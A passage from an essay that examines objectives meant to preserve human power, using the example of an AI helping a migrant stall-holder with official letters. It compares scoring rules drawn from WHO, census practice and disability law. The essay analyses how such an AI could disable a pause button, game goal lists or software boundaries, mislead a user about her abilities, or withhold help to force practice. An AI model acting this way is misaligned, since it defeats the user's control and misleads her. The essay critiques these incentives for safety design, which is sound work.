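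Heitzig and Potham do include that opportunity, which they count as one bit. The AI takes it away because Rosa might use it. If she would use it knowing what she would lose, the AI is overriding her decision for the sake of her other options. If she doesn't know, the AI could tell her. London and Heidari's conditions for paternalism allow a helper to override a competent adult only when nobody can give her the missing information, so they would rule out disabling the button in most cases.

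The model also leaves out the main reason for having an off switch. In the model, Rosa has a fixed chance of pausing the AI, whether or not it is working well, and the AI's help always increases her power, so a pause can only take that help away. In practice, she would be most likely to pause the AI when it had started misstating her income or sending letters she hadn't approved, and pausing it then might increase her power.

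The AI might not recognise this, because it relies on its own estimates. Suppose Rosa can deal with two kinds of letter alone but the AI thinks she can deal with only one, and γp is 1/5. The AI would leave the pause button working if it used the correct number, which gives a limit of 2/7, but its mistaken number gives a limit of 1/8, so it would disable the button. If it also overestimated how good its own letters were, Rosa would need the button more, but the AI would be even more inclined to disable it.

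Commitments don't solve this. Heitzig and Potham show that their AI has a reason to commit to predictable behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. A promise about how it will respond to each instruction would help Rosa. But in the case they analyse, the AI does best by committing to what it would have done anyway, so it might commit to keeping the pause button disabled. To guarantee that Rosa could pause the AI, its developer would have to make this a separate requirement that the AI could not give up for a higher score.

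The score also depends on the list of goals. If somebody added twenty kinds of routine form that the AI could handle easily, Rosa's power would rise from log₂ 9 to log₂ 29, or about 1.7 bits, even if she never received any of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, warn that an AI maximising this kind of measure could game the choice of goals, and they don't claim that the measure is a safe objective by itself.

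## Other ways to count a capability that depends on an aid

An AI that counts all of its own help gives Rosa the same score whether it has taught her to read or done everything for her, but it could count differently. Doctors, statisticians and courts have long had to decide whether to assess people with or without their aids, and they reached different answers because they had different purposes.

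### Walking sticks, glasses and two would-be pilots

The World Health Organization's International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health, approved in 2001, has two ratings for activities such as communicating, moving about and looking after oneself. The organization's overview, *The ICF* (2024), defines *capacity* as what a person can do in a standardised environment, often a clinical test, and *performance* as what she actually does in her usual environment. Assessors can rate each from 0 (no problem) to 4 (complete problem), and they separately rate how far her surroundings help or hinder her. The gap between capacity and performance suggests which changes to her surroundings could improve her performance.

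If a person walks with a stick, an assessor can find their capacity by taking the stick away, an example from a 2013 draft of WHO's practical manual. Removing the aid doesn't work in every case. An assessor can't safely withhold some medicines or switch off an implant, and can't observe how someone gets on with friends if the friends are absent. The assessor then has to estimate capacity from old records or by comparing different settings.

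The performance and capacity scores don't quite match aided and unaided capability. Performance is a functioning, something Rosa actually does, so her score would fall if she ignored a letter she could have answered. Capacity is measured in standardised surroundings, so a test of it might remove her dictionary and her neighbour along with the AI. The classification also has optional scores for performance without assistance and capacity with assistance, which come closer. WHO lets whoever is counting decide where to draw the line between disabled and not disabled, because the right place for it depends on the purpose.

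The Washington Group on Disability Statistics' *The Washington Group Short Set on Functioning (WG-SS)* (2020) is short enough for a census, with six questions on seeing, hearing, walking, remembering, self-care and communicating. The first is "Do you have difficulty seeing, even if wearing glasses?", but the question about walking doesn't mention sticks or wheelchairs. The group's *The Washington Group Short Set on Functioning* (2017), which specifies how to interpret the questions, counts anyone who needs a device or another person to walk as having difficulty walking. A woman who sees well with glasses therefore reports no difficulty seeing, while a man who gets everywhere in a wheelchair reports difficulty walking.

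The group wants to find people who would risk exclusion from school, work or civic life if nobody accommodated them, and then check whether they take part as much as everyone else. A census that left out people whose wheelchairs worked well couldn't show whether wheelchairs and ramps had given them an equal chance. The group makes an exception for glasses, which it regards as "within the skin" because they are very common and usually correct the problem completely. Without the exception, the census would pick out very many people who face no such risk. In places where hardly anybody has glasses, the group allows census takers to drop the clause.

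The group decides whether an aid is "within the skin" by how common and effective it is, whereas the test in the extended mind thesis is how closely a person has integrated the aid into her thinking. By the group's test, an AI that reads letters could become part of the person in one country before it did in another. The group counts only glasses that the respondent has and uses, so a statistician who followed the same practice would count the AI on Rosa's phone but not a better one she might have bought. The results wouldn't include Rosa's difficulty, though, because the group excludes difficulties that come from an unfamiliar language.

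American law has changed its rule on whether to take aids into account when deciding who is disabled. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protects people from discrimination at work if, among other things, they have an impairment that "substantially limits" a major life activity. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Sutton v. United Air Lines, Inc.* (1999) concerned twin sisters who had applied to fly for United. They had normal eyesight with glasses or contact lenses, but United turned them down because their eyesight without lenses fell below its minimum standard. The Court held, seven to two, that judges must take aids into account. The sisters lost because they weren't disabled when wearing their lenses, and the Court also rejected their argument that United had regarded them as disabled.

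The Court said that the Act covers what limits a person now, not what would limit her if she stopped using her aids. It added that a rule that ignored a medicine's benefits would also have to ignore its side effects, however severe. The argument it called critical was that Congress had put the number of disabled Americans at 43 million, while a count that ignored aids would have included more than 160 million. Like the Washington Group, the Court chose the rule that seemed to identify the right people.

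Congress thought the Court's decision protected too few people. In 2008 it passed *110th Congress Public Law 325*, which rejected the decision in order to restore "a broad scope of protection". Judges now have to disregard the benefits of medicines, artificial limbs, hearing aids and other assistive technology. Corada's *Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 (with amendments issued through 2008)* (1990) reproduces the Act's list. Judges still consider the benefits of ordinary glasses and contact lenses, which the official text on govinfo, the US government's publications site, defines as lenses intended to correct a person's eyesight fully.

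Judges must also disregard "learned behavioral or adaptive neurological modifications". Someone who is blind in one eye, for example, may have learned to judge distances by moving her head. Nussbaum would call that an internal capability, yet judges must ignore it along with the equipment. This rule makes sense for protecting people from discrimination, since nobody should lose that protection by learning to cope, but it would make no sense in a measure of how well people are able to live.

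### What an AI would do with a counting rule

An AI that tries to raise a number will change whatever the number depends on, whereas a census only records people's eyesight. So when a rule is meant for an AI, we also have to ask what the rule would reward, how the AI could raise the score without helping Rosa, and what the AI would need to know.

Heitzig and Potham's formula gives log₂ N bits of power to someone who is certain to be able to attain N goals. For Rosa's letters, different counting rules produce these scores, in bits:

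| What the AI counts | At the start | After a year, teaching version | After a year, doing-it-for-her version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything she can do with the AI | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Only what she can do without it | 1.00 | 2.58 | 0 |
| Everything, if the AI works 90% of the time | 2.94 | 3.08 | 2.90 |
| Everything, if the AI works 50% of the time | 1.91 | 2.75 | 1.58 |
| What she could do after switching to a rival AI | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

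The last row assumes that the rival can't help with one of the nine kinds of letter and that Rosa can't deal with that kind alone.

### Counting only what remains without the AI

An AI could calculate Rosa's power as if the AI were absent. Heitzig and Potham don't propose this, but it needs only a small change to their method. Teaching Rosa would then raise her score from 1 bit to 2.58, and doing the work for her would lower it to 0. The AI would also have a reason to give her other lasting help, such as persuading the licensing office to write to her in her own language.

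This rule works badly for people who can't learn the task. Suppose that Emil, who has the stall next to Rosa's, has had a stroke. He can deal with only one kind of letter alone, and teaching won't change that. With the AI he can deal with nine. He scores 0 bits in either case, so the AI gains nothing by helping him and would leave him to manage by himself if it had anything else to do. Like the measures that Sen rejected, this rule would give a disabled man no claim to help.

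Rosa would have problems too. If her reply to a tax demand is due tomorrow, writing it for her adds nothing to the score unless missing the deadline would reduce what she can do alone later, for example because she would lose the licence. The AI might therefore make her practise by refusing to write the letter. The Supreme Court's point about side effects also applies, because a rule that ignores the AI's help also ignores any harm the AI does while it is running. A letter that misstated Rosa's income would lower her score only if the damage lasted.

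The AI could also get round the rule by moving its help into another program. It might install one on Rosa's phone that answered letters automatically, and then count that program as something she has without the AI. She would depend on software as much as before, but would be less likely to notice when it went wrong. To prevent this, the developer would have to say which programs count as part of the AI, including copies of it and anything it has built.

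Even an honest AI would have trouble calculating the score, because Rosa's ordinary use of the AI doesn't show what she can do alone. It would occasionally have to give her a letter to answer without help. It would also need to know how soon to measure after the AI is removed, since her score might recover once she found other help.

### Allowing for the chance that the AI fails

Heitzig and Potham's formula can count the AI's help and still favour teaching if the AI expects to be unavailable some of the time. For the kinds of letter that Rosa can deal with alone, her chance of success stays at 1. For the others, it is the chance that the AI is working. The formula squares each chance before adding them up, so if the AI works 90 per cent of the time, Rosa's power after the teaching version is

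log₂ (6 + 3 × 0.9²) = 3.08 bits,

and after the doing-it-for-her version it is

log₂ (1 + 8 × 0.9²) = 2.90 bits.

The difference is only 0.17 bits. It grows to 1.17 bits if the AI works half the time, and shrinks to less than 0.02 if it works 99 per cent of the time. A dependable AI would therefore have little reason to teach, although its dependability may lead Rosa to rely on it more completely. With an AI that works 90 per cent of the time, Emil scores 2.90 bits under this rule, compared with 0 under the previous one, so the AI has a strong reason to help him.

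But the formula adds up goals one at a time, so its score doesn't reflect that a single failure would remove all of the AI's help at once. Suppose that Rosa, after the doing-it-for-her version, relied instead on eight human helpers, each of whom handles one kind of letter and is away one day in ten, independently of the others. She would score 2.90 bits, exactly as she does with one AI that is down one day in ten. Yet all eight helpers would be away together only about once in 100 million days, while the AI's outages would leave her able to handle only one kind of letter one day in ten.

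Heitzig and Potham's long-term measure can detect the difference if the AI treats an outage as a day on which Rosa has less power. With the simplest settings, each day's penalty is 1 divided by the number of kinds of letter she can deal with that day. Her average penalty would be 0.12 with the eight helpers and 0.20 with the AI. After the teaching version, both averages would be about 0.12, because she could still deal with six kinds during an outage.

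Appendix D of the 2026 version of Heitzig and Potham's paper goes further, describing an optional addition that would make the AI assume it may break down, whatever its real record. After the AI learns how the world works, the developer adds a fixed chance at every step that the AI stops acting, temporarily or permanently. Heitzig and Potham want this chance to be greater than 1 − γ, where γ is the AI's discount factor. If γ is 0.99, the chance must be above 1 in 100. The AI then has to expect a breakdown within the period that matters most to its score.

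The assumption makes a large difference for Rosa. Suppose the AI believes it has a 2 per cent chance of stopping for good on any given day. Her average future penalty, with later days given less weight, as the AI does, is then 0.15 after the teaching version and 0.70 after the doing-it-for-her version. If the AI expected to work for ever, the average would be 0.11 after either version.

The fixed chance also removes one incentive for the AI to make itself harder to interrupt. If the AI used its own estimate of its reliability, it could raise the score this way, which is already a problem in Heitzig and Potham's example of the pause and destroy buttons. The AI can't lower a chance that the developer has fixed, but it could still disable the pause button, because the calculation separately includes its estimate of how often Rosa would press that button.

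In Appendix D, the developer also allows for a small chance that the AI becomes permanently corrupted and from then on tries to reduce human power. This is sensible, because a corrupted AI could sign away Rosa's tenancy, whereas one that had merely stopped would leave her letters unanswered. She would be safer if she could read what the AI sent or shut it down.

As written, though, the method appears to give this danger almost no weight. Heitzig and Potham reverse the sign of the long-term measure when the AI becomes corrupted. Because the measure is a logarithm, reversing its sign turns a total into its reciprocal. Suppose γ is 0.99 and Rosa can deal with only one kind of letter from then on. If the AI has broken down, her future penalties add up to 100. If it has been corrupted, the same calculation gives 1/100. The AI would therefore treat its own corruption as far less serious than a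 breakdown and do little to prepare Rosa for it. Adding up her penalties the same way in both cases would avoid this.

Someone also has to choose the failure rate. Past outages are a fair guide to short interruptions, but not to a bankruptcy or a government order, which may happen once or never. The rate also depends on Rosa's circumstances, since she may lose her phone or run out of money for the subscription. A developer that wanted people to stay dependent could choose a low rate and defend it by citing a record of few outages.

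### Counting what Rosa could do with a rival AI

When someone breaks her glasses, she buys another pair. If AI tools become as common as glasses, it may be more realistic to ask what Rosa could do if this AI disappeared but its competitors remained. The AI would apply the same formula to a different situation. Heitzig and Potham don't discuss this variation, which comes closer to Pettit's concern about being at one supplier's mercy.

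If a rival could help with eight of the nine kinds of letter, Rosa would have 3 bits in either version of the year. The rule therefore gives the AI no reason to teach her. It rewards the AI for making it easier for other AIs to help her. The AI could save her licence number, past replies and notes on the dispute with her landlord in a form another AI can read. With these records the rival might manage the ninth kind too, which would raise her score to 3.17 bits. If no rival handled her language, her score would fall to what she can do alone, which is 2.58 bits in the version where the AI taught her and 0 in the other.

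An AI could exploit the rule by counting competitors that are of little use to Rosa. A competitor may charge more than she can pay, or run on the same company's model under a different name. Two separate competitors may be subject to the same government, as the American restrictions of June 2026 showed. The AI would therefore need to know how well the competitors work in Rosa's language, what they cost, how long switching takes and what could stop them all at once. A company has little reason to let its product investigate this thoroughly, so an outside body might have to supply the information.

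The rule has a deeper weakness when everybody follows it. Each AI would assume that the others were still available and conclude that Rosa wasn't dependent, because she could get by without it. None of them would have a reason to teach her, and she might lose the ability to answer any letter without an AI while every supplier's score stayed high. Ferdman's worry about people handing over many skills at once would apply, because no single supplier's count would show the loss.

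### Reporting both numbers to Rosa

WHO's practice suggests reporting two scores instead of one. The AI would tell Rosa how many kinds of letter she can deal with with its help and how many without it, and let her decide what to do about the difference. It would report nine and six after the teaching version, and nine and one after the other version. Rosa might be content with nine and one if her neighbour is always willing to help in an emergency. She might want more if she hopes to help her son with his schoolwork.

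The report could also include what the AI hinders. In WHO's draft manual, an assessor can record the same thing as a help in one area and a barrier in another. One example is a mother who supports her child but prevents him from becoming independent in his relationships. An assessor could similarly record Rosa's AI as a help with correspondence and a barrier to learning to read.

Reporting doesn't itself reward the AI, which removes one bad incentive but leaves others. If the AI chooses the letters for Rosa's unaided test, it can choose easy ones that reassure her nothing is wrong, or hard ones that convince her she could never manage without a subscription. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI with their objective might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when true beliefs would reduce what they could attain. It would be unwise to rely on such an AI as the only source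 of the figures. A literacy teacher or a consumer organisation could set the test instead.

To find out how Rosa would manage alone, the AI would have to let her try rather than just ask her. When the Washington Group tested its questions, people didn't reliably remember long introductions, which might include an instruction to answer "WITHOUT taking into account any help". Trying takes up her time and may cost her money if the letter is real, so old forms would be safer.

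Even accurate figures may not change what she does, just as the chess students kept relying on the AI too much even though they knew it. Some AI systems serve thousands of people, or act without consulting anybody, so they need a rule for when nobody is there to weigh the figures.

A developer could use the unaided figure as a floor. Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI could pursue some other goal as long as it didn't let their measure of human power fall. Their measure covers total power, including the AI's help, but a developer could apply the idea to unaided capability. The AI could then give Rosa any amount of help, provided that she could still deal with at least the two kinds of letter she started with. The version in which the AI teaches her would meet this condition, but the version in which it does the work for her would not. Emil would keep all of his help, since it doesn't reduce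 what he can do alone.

A floor is less demanding than a score, but it also achieves less. An AI could keep Rosa at two kinds of letter for the rest of her life and never break the rule. But if Rosa had a stroke too, her unaided figure could fall below the floor whatever the AI did. Heitzig and Potham warn that limits of this sort can be impossible to satisfy. The rule would need to separate losses the AI caused from those that would have happened anyway.

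### Asking whether Rosa would endorse the reliance

Rosa may not mind depending on the AI for tax forms but may mind very much depending on it for notes from her son's school. A rule could allow reliance that she would endorse on reflection, knowing what she was giving up. Under such a rule, the AI could do the work for her if she wanted her Sundays free and knew that her reading would suffer, but not if she had told it in January that she wanted to learn.

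This requires the AI to work out what Rosa wants, which Heitzig and Potham designed their measure to avoid. They do suggest a compromise, in which the AI gradually forms beliefs about what people want and gives likely goals more weight. The formula could then take account of Rosa's wish to read. Suppose the AI adds a second goal for each kind of letter, which is that Rosa answers it *by herself*. If these goals count as much as the others, her power is log₂ (9 + 6), or 3.91 bits, after the teaching version and log₂ (9 + 1), or 3.32 bits, after the other. If she doesn't care about doing it alone, the extra goals get no weight and both versions return to 3.17 bits. The AI would then have a reason to teach people who want to learn and to leave the others alone.

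However, the AI could influence the answer. After a year of pressing "send", Rosa may think of herself as someone who can't read official letters, and she may endorse the arrangement because she can no longer imagine another. Pettit's contented prisoner also approves of his situation. Rosa's answer would be better evidence if she gave it before the year began and again after trying a few letters alone, and if someone other than the AI asked. The AI's wording matters too. Rosa, tired after a day at the market, may reply differently to "Shall I take care of this for you?" than to "Would you like to be able to do this yourself?"

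A developer could state the rule in words instead of a formula. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude partly on a constitution, a document describing the values and behaviour it wants from the model. But according to *Claude's Constitution*, Claude's behaviour may not always reflect its ideals. A written rule about reliance is therefore evidence of what a developer intends, but someone would still have to test what the model does. The test would need to last for months, because a single finished letter looks the same whether or not Rosa wanted to learn how to write it. A tester could tell the model at the start that a user hopes to read her own post, send it fifty of her letters over the following year, and count how often it offers to let her try.

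Rosa's considered view could also help to set the floor. The AI might need her agreement before it let her ability fall below the two kinds of letter she could handle at the start. She could agree for market notices and refuse for anything to do with her home.
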